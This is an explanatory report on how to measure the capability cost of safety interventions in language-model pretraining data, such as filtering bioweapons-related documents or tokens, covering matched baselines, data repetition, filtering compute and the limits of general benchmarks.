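# Measuring the capability cost of pretraining-data safety interventions

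## What are pretraining-data safety interventions, and what can they cost?

A large language model learns most of what it knows from its training text. Pretraining-data safety interventions are changes to that text, or to how the model learns from it, that aim to make the model safer. For example, a developer might delete papers on dangerous viruses or add dialogues in which an assistant turns down harmful requests. The same change can make the model worse at things its users want. The capability cost is how much worse it is than a model trained the same way without the change. Developers sometimes call this a "safety tax" when deciding whether to adopt an intervention.

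### Pretraining, tokens and loss

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model. It is often also the stage that needs the most computation and data, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes. The model works through a very large body of text, mostly web pages, and at each point predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Loss measures how far off the predictions are. For a text of N tokens it is the average

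L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token | all tokens before it),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one to which it gave 0.05 adds 3.0, so lower is better. Training adjusts the parameters, the numbers inside the network, to bring the loss down. Along the way the model picks up grammar, facts and some ability to reason.

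Many developers then add a shorter stage, midtraining, which uses higher-quality or more specialised text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on 500 billion tokens of web pages and then on 50 billion tokens of a mixture. Half of this was web text, and nearly all the rest was academic papers, Wikipedia and question-and-answer material.

### The interventions

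Document filtering removes whole documents from the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues wanted a model without knowledge of subjects close to bioweapons. They used a language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on those subjects, pruned these to 6,178, and flagged any document that contained at least two of them. Their stricter filter deletes every flagged document. A less strict version scores the flagged documents with a classifier, a small network, and deletes only those above a threshold. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at the AI developer Anthropic skipped the keyword stage and scored every document for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

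Token filtering acts on individual tokens within a document. If a web article on hydroponic farming mentions salmonella in one sentence, a document filter has to keep or drop the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead classify each token in its context and apply either loss masking or removal to the flagged ones. With loss masking, the model still sees the flagged tokens but is not trained to predict them. Removal also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model doesn't see them. Masking keeps sentences coherent, but the model may still learn something from the flagged tokens. Removal prevents this but leaves sentences incomplete.

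Rewriting keeps a document's subject and changes its presentation. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Pretraining* that deleting unsafe pages would discard useful facts, so they had a language model rephrase such pages with explanation and context. In their example, a bare web page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child. The excerpt they print leaves out the town and the year, so rewriting can lose facts too.

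Reweighting changes how often the model trains on each kind of text, including by adding synthetic documents. Maini and colleagues turned the most harmful pages into dialogues that end in a refusal, and wrote web-style lessons on ethics. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes adding short safety reflections to pretraining text so that the model learns to recognise when its output has become unsafe.

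Another group of methods keeps the hazardous text in the training data but controls where the network stores what it learns from that text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reserves a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject (in one model, 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units). Text labelled as unwanted updates only the reserved part. That part is off during training on text known to be harmless, so the rest of the network learns to predict that text without it. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea by using a separate removable module for each of several subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A developer could then leave the virology module on for a vaccine laboratory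 and switch it off for everyone else.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combines filtering with active suppression. Every 50 training steps, it takes one step that raises the loss on a sample of the filtered-out documents.

### Target, adjacent and general domains

The target domain is the knowledge that an intervention is meant to remove, such as bioweapons knowledge. An adjacent domain is knowledge worth keeping that shares vocabulary, methods and facts with the target, as college biology does with bioweapons. The general domain is everything else, including history. The intervention is meant to lower scores on bioweapons questions, so only a drop on biology or history counts as a capability cost.

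The labels describe a subject's role in a particular experiment. Biology, for example, is the adjacent domain in three of the studies below and the target in the fourth. MMLU, mentioned below for two of the studies, is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

| Study | Target domain | Adjacent domain | General domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Subjects close to bioweapons | High-school and college biology | 53 other MMLU subjects, everyday reasoning |
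| Chen and colleagues | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemistry and biology | Prose, code, mathematics, MMLU |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | Biology | Other sciences, humanities |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | Culture, geography, history |

Separating target knowledge from adjacent knowledge takes judgement. O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of their adjacent and general tests because those subjects overlap too much with the target. Neither test would show whether a model had lost ordinary knowledge of virology.

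### Where the cost comes from

The most obvious drawback of filters is that they remove some benign text by mistake. O'Brien and colleagues reproduce some of the documents that their gentler, two-stage filter deleted from the midtraining data. These include a news item on oil prices during the Covid-19 pandemic, a Wikipedia article on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering.

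Filtering with a perfect classifier would still remove useful knowledge, because text in the target domain also teaches other things. For example, a paper on how a virus becomes more transmissible also explains how cells copy genetic material and how to interpret an experiment. Roland and colleagues point out that the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to make biological weapons. Token filtering can keep the harmless sentences of a hazardous paper, but it can't remove the harmful use of a fact while keeping the beneficial one. Methods that confine a subject to removable parameters have the same problem, because removing those parameters also removes any general knowledge stored in them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering one domain can substantially affect abilities in another.

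Removing text also leaves less unique text to train on. To keep training the same length, a developer must find replacement text or repeat some documents. Chen and colleagues drew their filtered data from a larger pool so that it had as many examples as the unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues repeated a small part of theirs. Modest repetition probably does little harm. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) cites earlier work that found diminishing returns only after about four passes over the same data, and a filter that deletes a tenth of the corpus requires about 1.1 passes over the rest. The problem is greater for developers who have already used most of the good text available, and for those who filter aggressively. Rathi and Radford, for example, tested thresholds that discard as much as half of all tokens.

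Filtering also changes the mixture of the remaining data. Most of the midtraining documents that O'Brien and colleagues removed were scientific papers, so simply deleting them would have reduced the share of scientific text and increased the share of every other subject. In their less strict filter, they compensated by substituting documents that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had cleared. Changing the mixture can improve some abilities and harm others. It is the main way that interventions that add text can reduce capabilities, because under a fixed training budget every token of refusal dialogue replaces a token of something else.

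Finally, filtering uses computation that could have gone into training. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their most compute-intensive pipeline used 2.62 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations in total, or 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10²² used to train one model. About half of that went into generating examples to train the classifier, which a developer only has to do once. The rest stays low because the keyword list takes almost no computation to apply and leaves fewer than one document in ten for the classifier to check. Using a large model as the classifier would take more computation. Chen and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's stronger models, too expensive to run over a full pretraining corpus, so they used a much smaller model.

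### Precision and recall

Two numbers describe how well a filter separates target documents from benign ones:

- Recall is the share of all target documents that the filter flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged documents that really are target documents.

Low recall lets hazardous text through, and low precision deletes benign text. Lowering the classifier's threshold usually raises recall but reduces precision. With a very low threshold, the classifier of O'Brien and colleagues removed about 5% of the midtraining documents. Another of their pipelines used a threshold of 0.5 and removed 2%. Safety-minded developers tend to favour recall because a model can learn from small amounts of relevant text. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which learned basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents.

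The keyword list shows the effect of that preference. On the harder of two evaluation sets, it had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. For every 100 documents it flagged for removal in that set, 44 belonged to the target domain and 56 were benign, and it missed about one target-domain document (44 / 0.98 ≈ 44.9).

It would be a mistake to carry the 44% over to raw web text. Precision depends on what the filter is sorting:

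precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)),

where r is recall, π is the share of target documents in the collection and f is the share of benign documents that the filter wrongly flags. In the labelled data of O'Brien and colleagues about 36% of documents belong to the target, far more than on the web. The benign ones are unusually hard as well, since many are general biology papers or web pages that the keyword list had already flagged. The published figures imply that the list wrongly flagged about 69% of them. On the actual pretraining corpus it flagged only 8.42% of all documents, so there f must be below 9%. The two differences pull in opposite directions: rarer targets lower precision, and easier benign documents raise it.

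There is some evidence on which effect is larger. To give their classifier more varied examples, O'Brien and colleagues had the language model Llama 3.3 70B label 74,865 web documents that the keyword list had flagged, and it assigned 8,538 of them (11%) to the target domain. The list flagged about 35 million of the roughly 410 million documents in the pretraining corpus, so at that rate the stricter filter would have deleted around 30 million benign ones. The estimate rests on a language model's labels, and nobody has checked it against expert labels on web text. O'Brien and colleagues did not score their filters on the real corpus because of the labelling effort, though they think the false-positive rate is likely to be high. Shilov and colleagues link the 44% to the removal of over 8% of the training data, but the two figures come from different collections of text.

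Chen and colleagues ran into a similar gap between test documents and real ones. They had no labelled data, so they tested their classifiers on exam answers written by a language model. When they added the classifier that scored best as a second stage, the filter got worse. They suspect this happened because real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

Precision also counts documents, not lost knowledge. If a thousand other pages report the same oil prices, deleting one doesn't reduce what the model learns, but deleting the only clear explanation of a laboratory method might. O'Brien and colleagues saw little change on general benchmarks even though they removed a lot of benign text. The only way to find out how much a filter reduces a model's capabilities is to train a model on the filtered data and test it.

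### Why experiments use proxy domains

Training large models is expensive, which limits what researchers can study. A $476,000 computing contract covered the pretraining runs of O'Brien and colleagues, whose models had 6.9 billion parameters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes experiments on pretraining data as costly, error-prone and slow to give feedback. Most researchers therefore train much smaller models, but these score near chance on advanced virology questions even when their data is unfiltered, so comparing scores with and without the filter doesn't show its effect. Shilov and colleagues, whose models had 64 million and 254 million parameters, give this as their reason for not using WMDP, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction.

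Researchers can get around this by using a proxy domain, a harmless subject that stands in for the hazardous one. Medicine is a common choice. Glarou and Jaggi give two reasons for it: small models learn enough medicine for its loss to be measurable, and biology is a related domain that can be checked for damage. Even so, Rathi and Radford found that models with 1.8 billion parameters did poorly on medical and related tests after training on ordinary web text, so they switched to a collection of educational pages. Work on a harmless subject is also easier to publish. O'Brien and colleagues did not release their collection of deleted documents, even though the knowledge they targeted was only closely related to real bioweapons knowledge.

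Testing an intervention on a proxy subject instead of hazardous text can misstate the capability loss. Glarou and Jaggi removed 20% of their corpus by token count to suppress medicine, and biology made up 3.7% of the tokens in the Wikipedia text of Shilov and colleagues, who say that real hazardous text is probably rarer. Removing more text leaves less unique text for training and changes the data mixture more, so a proxy may exaggerate the losses from these two effects. It may also understate the damage to neighbouring subjects, if bioweapons knowledge is harder to separate from biology than medicine is.

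## What must be held equal to measure the cost?

To measure a capability cost, a researcher needs a pair of models trained the same way, except that only one has the intervention. Chen and colleagues trained both models in each pair from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and took the difference in test scores as the effect of the filter. The unfiltered model can also come from an earlier project. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed discussion of AI systems from the training data to see how such discussion affects a model's behaviour. Their baseline started from the unfiltered model that O'Brien and colleagues had already pretrained, which saved most of a run of about 20,000 GPU-hours. Reusing a model this way only works if the new runs follow the same training recipe as the old one.

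"Trained alike" is ambiguous when the intervention removes text. The number of tokens a model trains on is

D = R × U,

where U is the number of unique tokens in the corpus and R is the number of passes over them. A filter lowers U, so something else has to change as well. The researcher can repeat some of the remaining text, bring in new text, or train for less time. The measured cost depends on which of these the researcher chooses.

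### Repeat, replace or stop early

If the researcher keeps D fixed and has no other text, the filtered model trains on some documents more than once. O'Brien and colleagues repeated documents so that their filtered models trained on 550 billion tokens, the same number as the baseline. With 8.42% of the pretraining documents removed, the model made about 1.09 passes over the rest (1 / 0.9158), assuming the removed documents were of average length. Tice and colleagues removed 9.3% of their pretraining data and filled the gap by drawing documents at random from what was left. Their filtered model trained on 500 billion tokens in pretraining, of which 453.5 billion were unique, and 50 billion in midtraining, of which 46.6 billion were unique. With random draws at these rates, about nine documents in ten appear once and nearly all the others appear twice.

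Holding the number of training tokens equal suits a developer who has a fixed compute budget and no spare text of similar quality. The measured cost then includes both the effect of removing content and any harm from repeating the remaining text.

A developer with spare text can keep U fixed too, as Chen and colleagues did by drawing the filtered data from a larger pool. The filtered model then doesn't need to repeat any text, so the difference between the two models comes from what the text contains. This comparison is right for developers who have more good text than they can train on, but it understates the capability cost for everyone else. It also assumes that the replacement text is as good as the rest of the corpus.

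The last option is to train for one pass over the data left after filtering. Shilov and colleagues did this with a set of children's stories that contained 466 million tokens of English and 718 million of Spanish, and treated the Spanish as the data to remove. With a perfect filter, the filtered model trained on the same English as the baseline but finished after about 40% of the training. The comparison shows whether the Spanish stories helped the model with English. This helps a developer decide whether some documents are worth the compute, but it is too pessimistic for a developer who would use the saved compute to train on other text. In their Wikipedia experiments, they kept the number of training steps fixed instead, so the losses from the two experiments don't measure the same capability cost.

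A shorter run also needs its own learning-rate schedule. Developers usually shrink the parameter updates towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss. A model stopped halfway through a long schedule misses that stage, so comparing it with a finished model would exaggerate how much the intervention reduces capability. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* avoids this by giving every run its own schedule.

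The replacement text also matters, as in the midtraining swap by O'Brien and colleagues. The keyword list flagged 9.36% of the midtraining documents and the classifier deleted 4.96%, so about 4.4% were flagged but then approved by the classifier. If one such document replaced each deleted one, their share roughly doubled, to 9.36%. Many of these documents are probably ordinary biology, so the filtered model got extra training in the subject where the filter was most likely to reduce its performance. A developer can copy the swap, so this is a fair test of the whole procedure, but it doesn't show how much capability deletion alone would remove.

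Interventions that add text raise the same question. Tice and colleagues added 5 billion synthetic tokens to the baseline's 500 billion instead of replacing web text, so the models given synthetic text trained for 1% longer.

### The displacement effect

When both models train on the same number of tokens, the filtered model gets more of the text that the filter kept. Its loss on general text can therefore improve even as its knowledge of topics close to the filter's target declines.

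In an example with invented numbers, a corpus of 100 billion tokens has 81 billion of general text, 14 billion of biology and 5 billion related to bioweapons. A filter removes all of the bioweapons text and, by mistake, 5 billion tokens of biology. The developer refills the remaining 90 billion to 100 billion with text in the same proportions as what is left. Suppose that training on 1% more text about a subject lowers the loss on it by 0.001, and training on 1% less raises it by 0.001.

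| | Unfiltered | Filtered and refilled | Filtered, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text read (billions of tokens) | 81 | 90 | 81 |
| Biology read | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| Bioweapons text read | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total read | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Change in general loss | – | −0.011 | 0 |
| Change in biology loss | – | +0.029 | +0.036 |
| Change on a test that is 90% general, 10% biology | – | −0.007 | +0.004 |

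On the mixed test, the filter improves the refilled model and harms the single-pass model. Both models get worse at biology. Real losses don't follow such a simple rule, and text on one subject also helps with others, but the filter's opposite effects on the mixed test don't depend on these details. They only require that the test contain much more general text than biology.

Shilov and colleagues saw this in their Wikipedia models. Both of their filters gave a lower loss on culture, history and geography than no filter, and they attribute this to the extra training on those subjects. Glarou and Jaggi also trained filtered and unfiltered models for the same number of steps. At all four model sizes, removing medical documents lowered general loss by 0.02 to 0.03 and made the model worse at biology questions. Their general test consists of held-out documents that pass the filter, which is the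 kind of text the filtered model had trained on more.

Token filtering may behave differently, because hidden tokens still take up places in the training sequence. If a run hides 15% of its tokens but processes the same total number as the baseline, the model learns from 15% fewer tokens. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, token filtering raised general loss by 0.02 to 0.06. The missing training signal could explain part of this increase, as could the gaps that placeholders leave in sentences.

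The improvement from displacement is a real benefit for a developer with limited compute, because the filtered model is trained on more general text. But the developer could get the same benefit without a safety filter by reducing the share of biology in the data, so the improvement doesn't show that hazardous text was holding the model back. One way to separate the effect of adding general text from the effect of removing hazardous text and biology is to train a third model for a single pass over the filtered data. In the example, that model is trained on the same 81 billion tokens of general text as the baseline, so any change in its general loss would come from removing the biology and bioweapons text.

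### When good text is scarce

All of this assumes that replacement text is available or that repeating text does little harm. Both assumptions become less certain as good text runs out. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) argues that training compute is growing faster than the supply of high-quality data. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) notes that when text is the limit, more compute only allows more passes over the same tokens.

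Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how much those passes are worth. They trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 passes and compared each with models that had read only fresh text. The value of a repeated token is

η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U),

where U_eq is the amount of fresh text that would give the same loss in one pass. If two passes over 10 billion tokens work as well as one pass over 19 billion fresh ones, then η = (19 − 10) / (20 − 10) = 0.9. They found that a second pass is worth 0.87 to 1.02 of fresh text. Further passes are worth less. The average value of the repeated tokens falls to a half after four or five passes in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter.

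They also fitted a formula for the extra loss compared with fresh text at equal compute:

ΔL ≈ 0.0203 × z^1.07, with z = (R − 1) × N / U,

where N is the number of parameters. The loss is in bits per byte, a unit that allows comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. The formula can show how much a filter's cost depends on the supply of text. Take a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter and a filter that removes 10% of the corpus, with D held fixed. A developer who would have made one pass now makes 1.11, and the extra loss is about 0.0001. If the developer was already making four passes, the filter raises this to 4.44 and adds about 0.0035, or 40 times as much. These figures cover only the repetition and not the lost content, and the 1.11 passes lie just outside the range that Chai and Xiong tested. For the 1.09 passes of O'Brien and colleagues the formula gives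 around 0.00002, a hundredth of the smallest difference that Chai and Xiong could resolve. Their models were far smaller, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that repetition wasn't a noticeable part of the cost in that study.

The way a developer repeats text also matters. Chai and Xiong found that reading the same block of data several times in a row raises loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the repeats out. Concentrating the repeats on fewer documents also raises loss. Tice and colleagues largely avoid both problems by drawing at random from the whole remaining corpus.

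The best number of passes over the training data can also depend on model size. With 1 billion unique tokens, it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. A filter that does no harm to a small model could therefore hurt a large one trained on the same corpus. Chai and Xiong found almost no decline in the best number of passes when the amount of unique text grew along with the model.

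Scarcity also makes it less clear what "the same recipe" should mean. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay, which keeps parameters small, cuts the harm from repetition by about 70%. If the filtered model repeats more text, its best settings may differ from the baseline's, and giving both models the baseline's settings would exaggerate the capability cost. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* deals with a similar problem by searching for the best model size separately for each method and budget. This approach is closer to what a developer would do, but it takes many more runs.

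With enough compute, the ranking of two datasets can even reverse. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* compares a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with five quality-filtered versions of it. The comparison uses the lowest loss found for each dataset at each amount of compute, across different model sizes and training lengths. The unfiltered sample was the worst choice when compute was low and the best when it was high. The paper estimates that unfiltered data could also become the best choice for a 240-trillion-token collection at around 10³⁰ operations, about 30 million times what O'Brien and colleagues used to train one model.

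These were quality filters, and they removed between 50% and 98% of the sample. Safety filters usually remove much less, and some of what they remove is good scientific writing, so the crossing point could be very different. Researchers also disagree about how general the pattern is. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that the best quality filter becomes less strict as compute grows, going from keeping the top 3% of documents to keeping the top 10% on one collection. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports no clear trend after accounting for noise, and suggests that the other result depends on extrapolation. Still, a cost measured in a short run with plenty of text may not hold for a developer running out of it. Rathi and Radford make a related argument for token filtering, that keeping the harmless parts of a document matters most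 when data is limited.

### The compute spent on filtering

Matching the training tokens leaves out the computation that the filter itself uses, which O'Brien and colleagues put at no more than 0.83% of training compute. They estimated the cost of training one model as follows:

8.32 × (6.86 × 10⁹ parameters) × (5.50 × 10¹¹ tokens) ≈ 3.14 × 10²² operations.

The usual multiplier is 6. Theirs is higher mainly because their software recalculates some intermediate results to save memory. The 0.83% is for running the classifier in both pretraining and midtraining, and it would be 1.16% with a multiplier of 6. Using only the keyword list in pretraining reduced the filtering total to 1.92 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.61%.

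A developer who already has the classifier would need only about 0.25% of training compute to filter a new corpus of the same size. Filtering's share of training compute should also fall for larger models, because filtering compute depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model trained on it. For a model ten times as large trained on the same corpus, the 0.83% would fall to about 0.08%.

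The estimate leaves out work done on ordinary processors, including the keyword search. It also leaves out how long the hardware was busy, which is what a developer who rents by the hour pays for. O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, or 2,880 GPU-hours, while training one model took 15,632. Filtering therefore used about 18% as much GPU time as training. The GPUs must have worked at less than a twentieth of their training speed during filtering, so better engineering could probably remove most of this time.

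It is hard to say whether these figures are typical. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that model cards, the documents developers publish with their models, often don't state how much data was filtered or how much compute the filtering took.

None of these figures includes the compute needed to test whether the filter does any harm. A paired run at full scale means training the model twice, which takes over a hundred times as much compute as the 0.83% used for filtering.

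## Do general benchmarks show a cost?

Most of the evidence on safety filters comes from two studies, one by O'Brien and colleagues and one by Chen and colleagues. Both found little or no loss of general ability on standard benchmarks. But scores on most of those benchmarks would barely have changed even if the filtered models had lost a lot of scientific knowledge.

### Five models and four benchmarks

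O'Brien and colleagues trained five models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on unfiltered data, and the other four covered every combination of the two training stages and the two filters. One filter was the stricter keyword list alone, and the other was the gentler list followed by the classifier. The scores below are percentages of correct answers.

| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | Average |
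|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 44.92 | 76.44 | 47.08 | 55.75 | 56.05 |
| Keyword list | Keyword list | 43.21 | 75.73 | 47.29 | 55.90 | 55.53 |
| Keyword list | List and classifier | 44.82 | 76.88 | 54.05 | 55.78 | 57.88 |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 43.91 | 78.35 | 51.81 | 55.41 | 57.37 |
| List and classifier | Keyword list | 43.16 | 77.20 | 48.86 | 55.67 | 56.22 |

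All four filters reduced the knowledge they targeted. The average score on two versions of WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the WMDP test, fell from 39.66% to around 30% in every case.

The average over the general benchmarks hides a drop in MMLU. Using the keyword list in both stages lowered MMLU by 1.71 points but the average by only 0.52. The model in the last row lost 1.76 points on MMLU, but its average rose because PIQA and LAMBADA improved. Most of the apparent gains come from LAMBADA. In the third row, it rose by 6.97 points, which accounts for 1.74 points of the average's 1.83-point gain. The average of the other three benchmarks changes by between −0.76 and +0.19 points.

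O'Brien and colleagues write in their abstract that they observed no degradation to unrelated capabilities, but in a blog post they report that filtering with the keyword list throughout led to "slight regressions in MMLU". They had expected more damage from deleting nearly a tenth of the data, and the result led them to think that developers are more likely to filter too little than too much.

The MMLU drop seems to come mainly from midtraining. The two models with the keyword list in that stage have the lowest MMLU scores, and most of the documents deleted there were scientific papers. But of the two models with the classifier in midtraining, the one whose pretraining filter deleted fewer documents scored lower (43.91% against 44.82%). Deleting fewer documents shouldn't lower the score more, so some of these gaps may be due to chance. A later section discusses this possibility.

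A separate experiment in the same paper gives another reason for caution. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to check that the filtered model's poor WMDP-Bio score came from a lack of knowledge and not from seeing too few exam questions in training. They trained the unfiltered model and the model in the third row on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, and tested both models before and after.

| | MMLU, unfiltered | MMLU, filtered | LAMBADA, unfiltered | LAMBADA, filtered |
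|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main results | 44.92 | 44.82 | 47.08 | 54.05 |
| Second experiment, before extra training | 45.70 | 44.74 | 51.87 | 54.10 |
| Second experiment, after extra training | 43.57 | 41.58 | 61.58 | 61.73 |

The first two rows describe the same two models, so they should agree. The filtered model's scores do, but the unfiltered model's LAMBADA score is almost five points higher in the second experiment. In that experiment, the filter lowers the MMLU score by about one point, compared with a tenth of a point in the first, and most of the LAMBADA gain disappears. After the extra training, the LAMBADA gap almost closes and the MMLU gap grows to two points.

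The extra training used 35.55 million tokens, less than 0.01% of the number already used to train the models, and it raised LAMBADA scores by 8 to 10 points. Exam questions can't have done much to improve the models' ability to follow a story. LAMBADA scores probably depend on something shallower, such as what kind of text the model predicts will come next, so the seven-point gain in the main results is weak evidence that filtering improved reading comprehension. Across all these comparisons, filtering lowered MMLU scores by zero to two points and had no consistent effect on PIQA or HellaSwag.

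### Scores measured above chance

Chen and colleagues trained their pairs of models at a size they call medium. On their synthetic test documents, the small classifier had an F1 score of 0.94, compared with 0.96 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Adding a search for hazardous names did not consistently help, so they used the small classifier alone.

They measured knowledge of weapons with WMDP. For abilities worth keeping they used MMLU's chemistry and biology questions, which they call natural science, along with all of MMLU, mathematics, prose and code. WMDP and MMLU offer four answers per question, so a model that knows nothing still scores about 25%. To allow for this, they report

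score = (accuracy with filter − 25%) / (accuracy without filter − 25%).

A score of 1 means no change, and 0 means that the filtered model does no better than guessing. On WMDP the unfiltered model got 33.7% right and the filtered model 30.8%:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67.

The 33% reduction that Chen and colleagues report is a drop of 2.9 points in raw accuracy. For a model that started at 80%, the same drop would be a reduction of only 5%.

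The formula also makes the MMLU drop in the other study look bigger. With the keyword list in both stages, O'Brien and colleagues' model kept 18.21 of the 19.92 points that the unfiltered model scored above chance, a loss of 8.6%. Reporting only the ratio of raw accuracies can make a loss look smaller than it is. For example, *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), which puts a marker before hazardous sentences in the training text instead of deleting them, reports keeping 93% of the original model's MMLU performance. If that is such a ratio and the original model scored 65%, the new model scored 60.5% and kept 89% of the original's points above chance.

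Prose and code need a different formula because they have no right answers to count. Chen and colleagues used perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss:

score = 2 − (perplexity with filter / perplexity without filter).

If the filter raises the loss by ΔL, the ratio is e^ΔL and the score is close to 1 − ΔL. A rise of 0.02 in the loss on code gives a score of about 0.98. The same score on MMLU means a drop of 0.4 points for a model that started at 45%. For both kinds of score, higher is better and 1 means no change, but they are not otherwise comparable, so averaging them would be a mistake.

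At the threshold they selected, Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in prose, code, mathematics, MMLU or natural science. At the other thresholds they tried, filtering didn't seem to hurt four of the five abilities. Mathematics results were noisier, with losses at some thresholds and gains at others. When they filtered too aggressively, the main damage was to natural science, which fits the idea that a filter mostly makes mistakes on text that resembles its target.

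The headline result may overstate the filter's performance. Chen and colleagues compared filters by their trade-off between WMDP and natural science, and reported the headline result at one selected threshold on those same tests. A threshold that scored well by chance would therefore look better than it is. This is less of a concern for prose, code and MMLU than it would be with a single pair of models, because those results were flat across thresholds.

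### What the benchmarks can detect

A benchmark can only reveal lost knowledge if its questions depend on that knowledge. Few of these general benchmarks test knowledge that a bioweapons filter would remove.

| Test | What the model has to do | Could removing biology text lower the score? |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer exam questions on 57 subjects | Yes, but biology and medicine are a small part of it |
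| Natural science | Answer MMLU's chemistry and biology questions | Yes |
| PIQA | Choose the sensible way to do an everyday physical task | Very unlikely |
| HellaSwag | Choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene | Very unlikely |
| LAMBADA | Predict the last word of a passage from its full context | Very unlikely |
| Prose | Predict ordinary text | Slightly, where the text mentions biology |
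| Code | Predict program text | Unlikely, apart from scientific software |
| Mathematics | Solve problems | Unlikely |

PIQA, HellaSwag and LAMBADA are still useful for checking whether a filter has made a model worse at everything, which, as O'Brien and colleagues explain, could make the model appear safer. A model that had become less fluent after losing a tenth of its training documents would have scored lower on them. But these commonsense and sentence-completion tests can't reveal lost specialist knowledge, because a model could forget how cells copy their DNA and still know that a towel is better than a fork for drying a plate. The three tests make up three quarters of the average in O'Brien and colleagues' results.

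O'Brien and colleagues count four of MMLU's 57 subjects as close to the filter's target: virology, medical genetics, and high-school and college biology. If every subject had equal weight, a filter that cut the score on those four by 10 points would lower the overall MMLU score by only 0.7 points (10 × 4/57). For those four subjects alone to explain the 1.71-point drop under the strictest filter, their scores would have had to fall by about 24 points on average, which would leave a model of this strength not far above guessing. Some of the drop therefore probably came from other subjects, such as clinical medicine, or from chance.

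The loss on ordinary prose has the same weakness. Suppose one in 200 tokens in a prose test involves biology, and a filter raises the loss on those tokens by 0.5, a severe increase. The overall loss would rise by only 0.0025, and Chen and colleagues' formula would give a score of 0.9975.

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model after training. *PreUnlearn* (2026) cites earlier work showing that fixed benchmarks such as MMLU can miss the collateral damage, because it falls on facts the benchmarks don't test. Filtering works differently and may damage different knowledge, but a fixed list of questions has the same blind spots in both cases.

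Using a larger benchmark doesn't necessarily help. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) ranked MMLU's subjects by how clearly each one separates better models from worse ones. The 16 clearest subjects together did this better than all 57. The paper also looked at 20 subjects in which at least 5% of the questions contain errors, and half of these were among the 20 least informative. For a safety filter, a short set of sound questions on sciences close to the filtered material, like the tests covered in the next section, would be more informative than a long exam that is mostly about law and history.

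### Weak models have less to lose

Even a well-chosen question can't show that a model has lost a fact it never learned. This is a floor effect. In a simple model of a four-choice exam, the test-taker knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, so

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/4.

Solving for k, the share of questions a model can answer without guessing, gives about 12% on WMDP for Chen and colleagues' unfiltered model and about 8% for their filtered one. For O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model, k is about 27% on MMLU.

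Suppose a filter removes a third of what a model knows about chemistry. A model that started at 80% drops by 18 points, which is easy to see, but a model that started at 30% drops by only 1.7 points. Chen and colleagues report an error of ±0.4 points for their WMDP scores, so a loss of a few percent of the weaker model's chemistry knowledge would fall within the error. They sensibly chose to test natural science, partly because it is vulnerable to an over-aggressive filter. But a model that scores 33.7% on WMDP is probably also weak at chemistry, so an unchanged chemistry score is less reassuring than it would be for a stronger model.

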